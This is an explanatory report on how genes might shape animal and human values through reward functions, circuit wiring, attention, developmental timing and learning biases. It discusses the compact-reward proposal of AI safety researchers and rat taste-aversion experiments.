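# How genes shape values other than through reward: wiring, attention, timing and learning biases

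## What it means for genes to shape a value

Animals differ in what they seek, avoid and care about, partly because of their genes. Genes carry instructions for making proteins and for switching other genes on and off. As an animal develops from fertilised egg to adult, these instructions contribute to a liking for sugar, a fear of heights or an attachment to a parent, although none of them resembles a desire. Biologists and psychologists have argued for well over a century about how this happens.

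One current view is that genes shape values mostly through reward, the internal signal that strengthens or weakens whatever behaviour or thought came before it. On this view, the genome supplies a fairly short rule for when to reward and when to punish, and the animal develops its values from there through a general ability to learn. Critics answer that genes also affect how circuits are wired, where attention goes, which lessons are easier to learn and at what age learning happens, and that each of these can change what an animal ends up wanting.

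In this report, a value is a lasting disposition to seek, avoid, care about or prefer something, whether or not the person or animal can state it. Examples include a rat's aversion to a flavour and a person's loyalty to a friend.

### Reward, estimate, behaviour and value

A girl eats at her grandmother's every Sunday and comes to love the lentil stew. When she tastes it, the fat and slight sweetness set off a reward, though nobody taught her to find these good. The philosopher Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, counts sweet tastes among the things that attract mammals from the start, and bitter tastes and pain among those that repel them. Psychologists call these primary rewards and punishments. The girl's reward function is the rule that turns her situation into a reward or punishment signal, and it includes nothing specific to her grandmother's stew.

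After a few Sundays the smell of frying onions on the stairs is enough to make her expect something good. This expectation is a learned value estimate. In the simplest textbook model it moves, after every meal, some fraction of the way towards the reward she actually got:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. If each meal is worth 1, the estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 after the first Sunday, 0.36 after the second and about 0.67 after the fifth. The estimate changed even though the reward was the same every time. A learned liking can also come to act as a reward. Carruthers cites research in which children ate broccoli dipped in sugar or peanut butter and came to enjoy plain broccoli for its own sake.

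The girl's behavior at the table is a poor guide to any of this. She may ask for a second helping to please her grandmother, or leave the bowl full because she has a toothache.

The value is the attachment that remains over the years. Long after her grandmother's death, a woman still cooks the old family stew every winter. She finds it rather bland but would be distressed to lose the recipe. Her estimate of how good the stew will taste has fallen and her attachment has not, so at least two separate things seem to be going on. By contrast, a value estimate that changes slowly may be enough to explain why rats, as Carruthers notes, go on fearing a light that once came with electric shocks after the shocks have stopped. A defender of the reward view could reply that the woman's nostalgia is also a reward, and a reply of this kind is nearly always available.

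Some of the confusion comes from reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning from reward, where "value" means the estimate. In the usual formulation, which Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, set out alongside findings on infants and animals, a learner tries to make the following sum as large as it can, on average:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

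Here s is the state of the world at each step, a is the learner's action, r is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Genes could in principle act on the reward function, the discount factor, the policy the learner starts with, or the sequence of states it encounters.

### How much a genome can hold

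Genes cannot list the values an adult should have. For one thing, no ancestor of the girl had tasted this stew. The human genome also has limited capacity. It contains about 3 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or roughly 750 megabytes.

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. Zador counts about 100 billion neurons with more than a thousand synapses (connections) each, or about 100 trillion synapses in total. Picking out one target neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. Zador says the genome's capacity falls short of this by six orders of magnitude or more. His figures give a shortfall closer to 600,000-fold, but the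 difference doesn't affect the argument. He also leaves out the strength of each connection, which would add a few bits per synapse.

Very small nervous systems don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. A complete list of the worm's connections would fit in about 7 kilobytes.

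The genome is too small to list every connection in a larger brain, but it could still encode the wiring more compactly. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) claim that the genome is far too small to specify an *arbitrary* circuit. Real circuits have a great deal of regularity. Zador points out that a single rule, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", wires up a grid of any size. His other example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That instruction fits in a sentence, and after enough search it yields a very elaborate network.

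Mitchell and Cheney (2024) make a related point about bodies in *The Genomic Code*. They reject the comparison of the genome to a blueprint because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the product. They think a recipe is a closer comparison, though still too vague for their purposes. A recipe specifies ingredients and conditions, and much of the result comes from the chemistry of baking, which the recipe doesn't need to describe. A recipe also allows for chance variation, which occurs in development even among genetically identical organisms in tightly controlled surroundings.

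A predictable environment can do for behaviour what chemistry does for the cake. Dupoux and colleagues report that the infant preference for faces is really a preference for a dark T-shaped pattern on a white background, which should take very little to encode. But the T-shapes nearest a cradle are nearly always the faces of the people who look after the child, so this crude bias gives her years of practice on the right objects, and she learns to recognise hundreds of individuals without any genetic description of them. If the T-shapes around her were different, the same bias would help her learn something else.

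The size argument therefore limits the length of the genetic instructions but not the complexity of what they produce. A thousand separate inherited rules, each about a page of text (3 kilobytes), would take up 3 megabytes, less than half a percent of the genome's capacity. Most of the genome has other functions, but there is still room for many special-purpose rules, and the calculation doesn't show whether they concern reward, wiring or attention. The claim that genes must work through simple reward circuits needs a separate argument.

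### What "innate" means

The word "innate" soon comes up in disputes about genes and values, but it has a poor record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), early twentieth-century psychologists published lists of human instincts that ranged from two entries to 110. Carruthers summarises the philosopher Paul Griffiths's argument that scientists should drop the word because it mixes up being fixed in development, being universal in a species and being an evolutionary adaptation.

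The word "innate" is still useful in a narrower sense. A trait is innate relative to some experience if it is organized before that experience occurs. The psychologist Marcus, who believes a good deal of mental machinery is built in, makes much the same point in *5 myths about learning and innateness*. He writes that such machinery arises through the processes of developmental biology "independently of specific experience". The word "specific" matters because a trait can be innate relative to one experience and still depend on others.

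Konrad Lorenz, a zoologist who helped found the study of animal behaviour in the wild, held a much stronger view. According to Brigandt's *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, he thought that instinctive behaviour patterns are rigid and that experience does not modify them as the animal grows up. His test was the deprivation experiment, which Senchuk's *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* illustrates with the stickleback, a small fish whose males have red bellies. The experimenter keeps a stickleback from learning that its rivals have red bellies, then shows it a red-bellied rival or a dummy. If the fish fights normally, Lorenz concluded, it has innate information about its rivals.

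The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this approach in 1953 and became its best-known critic. He thought the split between innate and learned behaviour was confused and useless for finding out how behaviour develops. The stickleback, for example, had never seen a red rival before, but it had swum, fed and seen light and colour. Its performance is good evidence that it did not need to see a rival first, but no evidence that its other experiences were irrelevant. Brigandt adds that Lorenz never gave up the dichotomy.

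The innate and learned parts of a behavior cannot always be separated. In *How an Instinct is Learned*, Hailman (1969) studied how gull chicks feed, a textbook instinct, and concluded that this behavior is incomplete at birth and that its normal development depends strongly on the chick's experience.

So "innate" does not mean "unlearned", although some careful writers, including Carruthers, use it that way. He counts as learning any process that extracts information from input according to rules. This usage works well for his purpose, because he is mostly interested in knowledge that everyone agrees people learn somehow, and the open question is what kind of learning they use. He also concedes that it is extremely hard at present to separate learning from maturation that depends on experience, and a gull chick is a clear example of that difficulty.

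Two other readings of "innate" cause confusion. One is that innate traits cannot change. Carruthers calls this a fallacy, because bitter tastes are innately unpleasant and people still come to enjoy them. The other is that each innate behaviour has a gene, or a set of genes, that produces it and does nothing else. Elman and colleagues (1996) had misgivings about the word "innateness" in their title, *Rethinking Innateness*, because, at the extreme, people take it to mean this. Something innate can even be a way of learning. Marcus observes that the linguist Noam Chomsky's proposed language acquisition device, often cited as the most extreme example of belief in innateness, is a specialised learning mechanism.

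### The channels

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist William McDougall defined an instinct in 1908 as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, feel a particular excitement about them and act towards them in a particular way. It is more useful to consider attention, feeling and action separately than to combine them as this definition does. In this report, a channel is any route by which genetic differences change the values an animal ends up with.

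| Channel | What genes affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Which events feel good or bad | Sweet tastes attract mammals without any training (Carruthers) |
| Wiring | Which circuits form, and so which behaviour comes ready-made | Deer mice that grow up with foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow (Zador) |
| Ease of association | Which pairings an animal learns quickly | One bout of nausea can make a recently eaten food disgusting, while a liking for a new taste can take many exposures (Carruthers) |
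| Attention | What an animal looks at or listens to first | Newborns turn towards speech sounds (Dupoux and colleagues) |
| Timing | When a circuit is open to experience | Some parts of the brain are highly changeable only at certain stages of development (Dupoux and colleagues) |
| Self-produced experience | What an animal does that then gives it something to learn from | Infants try out sounds that do not resemble the speech around them, and so practise using their voices (Dupoux and colleagues) |
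| Learning parameters | How learning itself runs: its speed, its patience, its appetite for novelty | An animal that explores more finds rewards that a more cautious one never meets |

The rows overlap. Nausea is a punishment, so it belongs to reward, but it is in the third row because learners associate it with food rather than with the wallpaper. Dupoux and colleagues describe critical periods as a learning-rate schedule, which would make timing a learning parameter that changes with age.

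### The same-reward comparison

To separate reward from the other channels, we can ask whether two animals given the same reward for the same events could still end up with different values. If they could, something other than reward is involved; otherwise, the genetic difference presumably lies in the reward function. Each of the nine cases below includes a brief answer to this question.

Suppose two children get the same pleasure from eating lentil stew at their grandmother's table, but one watches the pot while the other watches the grandmother. If learning credits the pleasure to whatever each child was attending to, one may grow up fond of lentils and the other fond of company. Now suppose the children notice the same things but differ in patience, and each can have a reward of 1 now or 2 after three steps. A child with a discount factor of 0.5 values the later reward at 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25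 and takes the 1. A child with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46 and waits.

Differences in learning rate are trickier. After five Sundays, a child with an α of 0.5 reaches an estimate of 0.97, against 0.67 for the girl with 0.2. This difference disappears if the Sundays continue, because both estimates approach 1, but it may last if the grandmother moves away after the fifth.

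The comparison has three weaknesses. When animals' behavior affects what they experience, two animals encounter different events, so "the same reward for the same events" has to mean that each event would bring the same reward if it happened. Experimenters can give two rats the same shock, but they can seldom check that it sets off the same internal signal in both. Finally, if the answer is "yes", a defender of the reward view can try to redescribe the other channel as extra reward. How far they can do so depends partly on formal results about reward shaping, the practice of adding reward to guide learning.

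## The proposal that genes specify values through a compact reward function

Everyone in this debate accepts that genes determine some of what feels good or bad, and Rolls (2023) builds a theory of emotion and motivation on that assumption. The compact-reward proposal is the stronger view that genes shape values *mainly* through a reward function, one much shorter to describe than the adult values that develop from it.

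Although the proposal is about brains, several of its recent defenders work on AI safety. They want to know how to give a learning machine particular values, and people are an example of learners who usually come to care about one another. The genome's limited capacity does not prove that genes have to work through reward, but in 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner offered an argument that might prove it.

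### The missing address

A man opens a letter from the hospital and learns that he is dying. What reaches his eyes is a pattern of black marks on white paper, much like the pattern in a letter about a dental check-up, yet only the first letter terrifies him. Could genes have built a circuit that connects the thought of death directly to fear? Turner thinks this very unlikely, for the following reasons:

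1. People learn the concept of death during their lives.
2. The neurons that come to carry the concept depend on how learning happens to go, so their location is unpredictable.
3. A circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, and at no other time, would need a connection to those neurons.
4. Genes can lay down connections only between places they can specify in advance.
5. So genes cannot build the circuit.

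Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts of cheating on a partner, being scammed, seeking power, having lower status than someone else and being with one's family. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer might tell the AI to maximise the number of trees in its model of the world, but nobody can say before training which parts of the network will represent trees.

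Raw sensation is different because the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, are in a predictable place. Turner is willing to suppose that genes connect a detector for cute faces to these cells and that the detector triggers a reward. He concludes that genes hardwire fairly simple machinery and that most human values and biases come from learning that uses this machinery.

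One objection to the second step is that concepts might form in predictable places. Part of the visual cortex reliably comes to detect edges and other areas detect shapes, so perhaps the concept of a person always forms at a certain position relative to these. Turner replies that people born blind have a very different arrangement of brain areas, so a circuit that read from the usual position would pick up something else. If that circuit made people care about others, people born blind would lack an important source of that concern. Turner sees no sign that they do, so the circuit either matters little or does not exist.

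This is a good argument against a fixed location, but a circuit might find the concept by example instead. Suppose genes encoded crude sketches of ten trees and, once the brain had developed, some process picked out whichever neurons responded most strongly to all ten. Those neurons would be close enough to a tree concept, wherever they were. Turner accepted that such workarounds were possible but doubted them, and he estimated the odds by judgment rather than calculation. He put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of Daniel Lehrman's criticism of the word "innate".

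Turner then sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. The genome may reach learned concepts in a way that AI engineers could copy, it may reach them in a way that engineers cannot copy, or it may have no direct access to most of the concepts that interest us. He believes the last. More than one could be true, since genes might reach a handful of concepts and miss the rest. The third possibility also depends heavily on what counts as "direct", and Ngo objected that what one person calls a roundabout method, another might call direct specification.

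Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that acts in the kinds of situation where reward once strengthened it. The smell of frying onions, for example, might activate a girl's stew shard. An adult's values are a collection of such shards. A shard can keep influencing behaviour after the original reward has faded, which would explain why a woman still cooks a family stew she now finds bland. Pope thinks most high-level values emerge from simple reward circuits and the surroundings in which people grow up. He suggests that even sexual desire is mostly due to reward circuits that change with age, with "possibly some hard-coded attention biases". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has objected that many human values are heritable.

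### Two subsystems and a few thousand lines

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. In his account, the Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas, whose learning algorithms start from random settings. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific rules, set by genes, that generate the primary rewards. Byrnes puts the Learning Subsystem at more than 90% of human brain volume. He argues that the cortex learns in broadly similar ways in squirrels and people, and that squirrels bury nuts mainly because their Steering Subsystem rewards different things.

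If the cortex learns from scratch, genes cannot guarantee that it will recognise any particular thing, so the Steering Subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, which often means a bird is diving at it. Byrnes thinks genes connect a brainstem detector directly to a circuit for running away. This is wiring rather than reward, and it suits a situation where the mouse may not survive its first mistake.

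Byrnes borrows the programmers' term "business logic" for rules that meet a specific practical need. His *Book review* of Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain* gives the example of an animal close to starvation, which should have less sex drive, tolerate more pain, feel hungry and find eating more rewarding. He guesses, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode for the human hypothalamus would run to a few thousand lines. Pseudocode is a program written for human readers, with the technical details left out. At 50 characters a line, 3,000 lines would take up 150 kilobytes, or about 0.02% of the genome's capacity. Listing an adult's likes and dislikes, down to particular songs, streets and colleagues, would take far more text.

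The estimate only roughly indicates the length of the reward function. It leaves out the brainstem, which has its own rules, and includes functions such as producing a fever and concentrating urine. Pseudocode such as "Feel hungry" is also short only because it omits how to build the neurons that carry it out.

### How a spider becomes frightening

Byrnes's most detailed account of how genes influence learned values starts with a detector in a visual area of the brainstem, probably the superior colliculus, that responds to the way a spider skitters across the floor. The detector is crude. It also responds to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it can miss a venomous spider that sits still. When it fires, it triggers an inborn reaction that makes the person tense and jittery.

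The detector cannot explain why people also get nervous when somebody tells them that there is a spider behind them. For this Byrnes adds a predictor, a small learning circuit in the amygdala or a neighbouring area. The predictor receives signals from the cortex about whatever the person is seeing or thinking, and it learns to predict the brainstem's reaction. The simplest version uses the same rule as the girl's estimate of her grandmother's stew, with a separate weight for each concept:

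prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + α × (reaction − prediction) × xᵢ

Each x is 1 if a given concept is active in the cortex and 0 otherwise, each w is the weight the predictor gives to that concept, and α is again the learning rate. Concepts that are active when the jitters occur gain weight. Later, the word "spider" is enough to activate the spider concept, and the predictor's output can bring on the jitters by itself.

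This answers much of Turner's puzzle. The predictor finds the spider concept through ordinary learning from examples. Genes don't need to specify where the concept is in the brain, because the predictor gives weight to whichever neurons help it predict the reaction.

The reaction can still become attached to the wrong concept, which Byrnes illustrates with a daydream about Taylor Swift. Suppose a spider appears at the edge of a man's view during this daydream. His brainstem reacts, so the reaction is 1, but the active concept is Taylor Swift. If α is 0.2 and this happens five times, the man learns to be nervous about Taylor Swift, who ends up with a weight of 0.67, while spiders have a weight of 0.

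Byrnes's solution is involuntary attention. When the detector fires, it also sets off an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces the person to think about what is in view. The daydream stops, and the spider concept becomes active and gets the weight of 0.67. The same fright can therefore produce two different aversions, depending on where attention goes. So even in the account of Byrnes, a leading defender of the proposal, the same reward can lead to different values.

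The Steering Subsystem also controls when the predictor learns. Byrnes suggests that α drops to zero while a person is remembering or imagining, so that the predictor still produces its output but does not change. If α stayed at 0.2 in the simple model above, every thought about spiders with no spider present would count as a false alarm. Ten such thoughts would reduce the weight from 0.67 to about 0.07, and the fear of spiders would fade.

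Byrnes uses the same ingredients to explain compassion, with attention helping determine whose feelings the reward is about. In his account, the sight or thought of another person briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. The Steering Subsystem can then treat any feeling represented in the cortex at that moment as the other person's, and respond with pleasure or displeasure.

He calls the two subsystems, the detectors, and the predictors "rock-solid" in his mind, feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and learning rate, and describes his specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know how the brainstem would adjust the learning rate, though he suspects the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. The latest version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026), still includes control of attention and learning rate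 in the account and still calls the account a sketch.

### Many training signals, switched on in stages

Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, agrees with most of this but emphasises how many training signals there may be. In December 2025 he told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers tend to use mathematically simple loss functions. A loss function measures how badly a learner is doing, and learning consists of reducing it. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many loss functions for different areas of the brain, and that they switch on at different stages of development, together forming a curriculum.

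Patel said this could fit into a small genome because a reward function can be a single line of code, and a thousand such lines take up little space. Marblestone agreed that the solution could be compact, partly because predictors extend each rule to situations that evolution never encountered. His example was his own embarrassment at the thought that the AI researcher Yann LeCun might be listening and find his theory badly explained. No gene refers to LeCun, but a crude inborn response to disapproval could train a predictor that applies to him. Marblestone added that a rule such as the spider reflex probably needs its own cell types or wiring instructions, so that the right neurons connect without any learning. One-line rules do save space, but Patel's estimate leaves out what is needed to build the circuits.

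In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone offers songbirds as evidence that the brain can compute elaborate rewards. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons, which carry the training signal, respond according to whether a note comes closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals are suppressed, and it performs the song as it has learned it so far.

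The songbird supports the proposal only in part. A rule such as "reward notes that match the memorised song" can be very short, but it doesn't specify which song. A gene that affected when the bird memorises songs, or which adult it attends to, could change the song it later tries to sing without changing the rule.

Some inborn training signals may involve no reward. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants could learn to recognise hands. The model starts with an inborn detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector supplies labelled examples of hands. If the infant also has an inborn face detector and assumes that eyes tend to look towards hands, it can start to work out where people are looking. None of these steps requires anything to feel good or bad.

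Marblestone writes that Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details and that testing it properly would probably require large brain-mapping projects. His evidence includes the fruit fly's dopamine neurons, of which there are about 20 kinds sending signals to different compartments of its learning centre, and the great diversity of cell types in the mammalian hypothalamus and brainstem. The fly's neurons make a single all-purpose reward signal look unlikely, but they do not show that reward matters more than wiring or attention.

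### The body as a go-between

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner framed the problem wrongly. Turner asks how genes could connect rewards to a newly built learner full of unfamiliar concepts. Kulveit points out that organisms found food, avoided danger and reproduced long before any of them had a cortex, and that many still do so without neurons. Working control systems for these goals therefore already existed when more powerful learners appeared, and evolution could connect the learners to those systems through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state.

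When a woman sees a man with a knife, older circuits release stress hormones, her heart races, and her brain senses the change. Because the brain is always learning to predict its inputs, including those from inside the body, it comes to link the concept of an armed stranger with that state. In Kulveit's view, the genome doesn't need a way to locate the concept, because learned concepts form partly to predict bodily signals and so are already tied to them. He thinks this makes it fairly easy for genes to shape values involving things like sex and love for family. Jacob Cannell has a similar idea called "proxy matching", in which a simple inborn circuit stands in for a learned concept until the brain has learned it.

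Turner agreed that the older circuits exist and said his argument would have been stronger if he had discussed them. But he asked how anyone knows that these circuits give genes access to abstract concepts, which was the point in dispute. He also could not see how bodily signals would make love for family easier to specify.

Kulveit's account works best for hunger, because the body measures its own energy stores and a brain that predicts the measurement will learn about food. It is harder to name a bodily measurement that stands for "my sister". A feeling of warmth or calm in her company could serve only if something produced it for her and not for a stranger, and how that happens would still need explaining. On evolutionary timing, Chen and Macosko (2026) note in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the common ancestor of all vertebrates already had both a hypothalamus and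 a forerunner of the cortex. This counts against a simple story of a new brain added to an old one, though bodily control is older than both structures.

Kulveit's objection also doesn't clearly separate reward from sensation. The brain perceives a racing heart and may also work to avoid it. If such bodily states count as rewards, his account is a version of the compact-reward proposal, but if they count as sensory input, genes are shaping values through what the animal feels and learns to predict.

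### What belongs in a reward function

The proposal's defenders all accept that genes also work through channels other than reward. Turner lists the brain's learning architecture and the learning settings of different regions among the things genes specify. Pope allows for attention biases, Byrnes's spider example depends on one, and Marblestone's training signals depend on developmental timing. Defenders and critics therefore disagree about how much these other channels contribute and how much the term "reward function" covers.

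Some uses of the term "reward function" are very broad. Chen and Macosko apply it to the organism's whole Steering Subsystem, which they say includes the circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles in swallowing. That circuit is an inherited motor programme, which is different from a reward for swallowing. If everything the Steering Subsystem does counts as reward, the proposal is hard to disprove, because reward then includes attention, learning rates and ready-made behaviour by definition.

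The term is much narrower in reinforcement learning, where r(s, a) is only a number for each state and action. Some of the disputed channels fit this definition fairly easily. For example, Chen and Macosko mention that inborn drives change in strength at puberty, and a reward function can account for this if the state s includes the animal's hormone levels. The spider example is harder to fit. The reward from the fright is the same number whether the man is thinking about spiders or about Taylor Swift, but he attributes the fright to a different concept in each case.

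Turner's argument doesn't establish how much each channel contributes. Even if every step is correct, genes could still make one person bolder than another mostly by adjusting how quickly each learns from a fright. The wiring of the predictors also matters. If genes supplied a nausea predictor with signals about taste but none about sight, it could never learn to respond to how food looks, however often the person felt sick.

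## Rats: tastes are linked to illness, lights and sounds to pain

Rats behave much as if they had a nausea predictor that receives signals about taste and almost none about sight. A rat that falls ill after drinking sweet water beside a flashing light will later avoid sweet water but hardly avoid the light. If the rat gets an electric shock instead of falling ill, it later avoids the light but keeps drinking sweet water.

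In the 1950s most psychologists believed that the same laws governed all learning, so they could discover those laws by studying rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking at keys. The textbook writer Myers quotes the learning researcher Gregory Kimble, who claimed in 1956 that responses could be conditioned to "any stimulus that the organism can perceive". These psychologists would have predicted that a light might be a weaker cue than a taste, but that it would then be weaker whatever followed it.

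The American psychologist John Garcia came across the problem while studying radiation. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that low doses had little obvious effect on Garcia's rats, except that they drank less in the radiation chamber. The chamber had plastic water bottles, while the home cages had glass ones, and Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When he added the sweetener saccharin to the water, the rats drank much less in the chamber.

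### Bright, noisy, sweet water

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever the rat licked it. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea, and gave others shocks to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the rats with the taste alone and with the light and noise alone.

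| Cue in the test | Rats that had been ill | Rats that had been shocked |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Strong aversion | Little aversion |
| Light and noise | Little aversion | Strong aversion |

The left-hand column alone would prove little, because saccharin might simply be easier to notice than a light and a click. But in that case the shocked rats should also have learned more about the taste, and they instead learned more about the light and click. Illness also can't just be a worse punishment than shock, because it would then have produced the stronger aversion to both cues. Domjan, whose laboratory did much of the later work, considers this crossover essential to any experiment of the kind. He adds that people tend to describe the result as a peculiarity of poisoning, although the table shows that how rats learn about pain is just as peculiar.

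Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and got the same pattern. Rats avoided pellets of a particular size after shock and pellets with a particular taste after illness.

### Jumpy rats and newborn rats

The original experiment was flawed because every rat had experienced the cues together with a punishment. Without other rats for comparison, nobody could be sure that learning was responsible. A rat that has recently had a shock might be jumpy about lights and noises in general, and one that has recently been sick might be wary of any odd taste.

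Domjan and his student Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects exist but are brief. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise if they had been shocked immediately before the test, but not if they had been shocked five minutes before it. Rats made ill by a lithium injection were warier of a new taste 35 minutes after the injection, but not six hours after it.

To rule out jumpiness as an explanation, Miller and Domjan gave every rat both illness and a shock, and varied only which one came straight after the cue. Some rats became ill right after tasting saccharin and were shocked the next day, while others had the shock first and the illness the next day. When tested on the sixth day, only the rats whose illness had followed the taste avoided saccharin. Among rats that had seen a flash of light instead, only those shocked straight after the flash avoided it, and in both cases one pairing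 was enough.

These rats were adults, and every meal they had eaten combined a taste with sensations from the gut. They might have learned early on that tastes predict what happens inside the body and that sights and sounds predict what happens to the skin, in which case genes would have little to do with the selectivity. Gemberling and Domjan tested this in 1982 with one-day-old rats. Rat pups are born with their eyes and ears closed, so the experimenters used the feel of smooth cardboard in place of light and noise. Illness gave the pups an aversion to saccharin but not to cardboard, and shock gave them an aversion to cardboard but not to saccharin.

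Domjan concludes that the selectivity probably has a strong genetic basis, but grants that someone could still attribute it to experience in the womb. His conclusion seems fair, though the pups' results concern touch and aren't direct evidence about sights and sounds. The evidence is also more limited than the effect's fame would suggest. Domjan estimated that fewer than a dozen of the roughly three thousand reports of taste aversions published by 2015 had included all four combinations of cue and punishment.

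### The gap between drinking and illness

Garcia, Frank Ervin and Koelling also reported in 1966 that rats learned to avoid a flavour even when the illness came long after the drink. Researchers have since produced taste aversions with gaps of up to 12 hours, whereas most other conditioning works over seconds. Rozin and Kalat (1971) thought the two findings each challenged a different generality about learning, and proposed that animals have somewhat different learning mechanisms for different situations.

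The two findings may be connected. A rat sees and hears many things between a meal and a stomach ache, and if it linked the ache to all of them, they would compete with the taste. A rat that disregards sights and sounds when it feels sick has far fewer candidates. The psychologist Samuel Revusky explained learning over long delays this way. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-day-old pups were already selective but learned only when the lithium injection came immediately after the taste, not when it came 30 minutes later.

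In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025), Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues traced how the brain of an adult mouse links a flavour to illness that comes half an hour later. Their mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some, while others had drunk it on each of the previous four days. Thirty minutes later, the researchers injected the mice with lithium chloride to make them ill. In a test two days later, the mice that had been new to the flavour avoided it, and those that already knew it still preferred it to water.

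The researchers also recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala. A new flavour activated 34% of these neurons, compared with 17% for a familiar flavour and 11% for water. Nearly all of the flavour neurons quietened down when the mouse stopped drinking, before the illness began. Sickness then set them off again through cells in the hindbrain called CGRP neurons, which send signals about malaise to the amygdala. When the researchers activated the CGRP neurons artificially, the neurons that had responded to the flavour fired again, while those that had responded to water hardly did. The flavour neurons that reacted most strongly to this signal also responded more strongly to the flavour when the mouse next drank it.

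This looks much like the predictor in Byrnes's account, with a punishment signal from the hindbrain training a circuit in the amygdala. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute the learning partly to "built-in priors", meaning that sickness preferentially reactivates the neurons for recent flavours. They think a new flavour may leave a chemical trace that keeps its neurons responsive, but they don't yet know how specific the reactivation is to one flavour among several. They compared a new flavour with water and with the same flavour once it was familiar, so their results explain how rats link a flavour to illness after a delay better than why rats fail to link illness to a light.

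*Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that some CGRP neurons respond to drinking itself, and that these are different cells from the ones that respond to sickness. Silencing CGRP neurons only during drinking prevented the aversion. The cells that deliver the punishment therefore belong to a population that also helps register what the animal drank, which makes it hard to separate "reward" from "wiring" in this case.

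### Preparedness and the charge of circularity

In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that animals are *prepared* to learn some associations, unprepared for others and "contraprepared" for a few, which they learn only with great difficulty or never. He called this selectivity preparedness and measured it by how much experience an animal needs before it learns. A rat that avoids a taste after one bout of illness is highly prepared to connect the two. Seligman soon applied the idea to human phobias, including the fear of snakes.

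Critics objected that this was circular. Preparedness was supposed to explain why rats learn so quickly to avoid tastes that precede illness, but the evidence for preparedness was that same quick learning, so the term, used this way, only renamed the result.

Evolutionary history seems to explain why rats link taste with illness, but such explanations are easy to invent once the results are known. Taste has presumably been a better guide to poison than flashing lights, so rats that connected taste with illness would have survived more often. In 1971 Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral gave rats and bobwhite quail water that was both sour and blue, and made them ill about half an hour later. The rats then avoided sour water but not blue water, while the quail avoided both, and blue more strongly. A similar explanation fits the quail, which find their food largely by sight and so would presumably learn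 more from colour. But if the rats had avoided blue water, someone could have explained that too, by pointing out that mould is often blue.

To test the idea, researchers needed a case in which they knew the evolutionary history in advance. Fruit flies can provide one because their generations are short. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, had already shown that learning in general could evolve in the laboratory. For 51 generations they favoured flies that learned which of two egg-laying surfaces was paired with quinine, a bitter chemical, and still avoided that surface hours after the quinine was gone.

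Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested whether evolution can change which cues flies learn about best. Their mathematical model predicts that a population will become better at learning from cues that reliably signalled consequences for its ancestors. They kept populations of flies in surroundings where either odour or colour was the more reliable sign of quinine, then compared how well the flies learned after 40 generations. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news site, that some populations had come to learn about odour better than colour and others about colour better than odour, as the model predicted.

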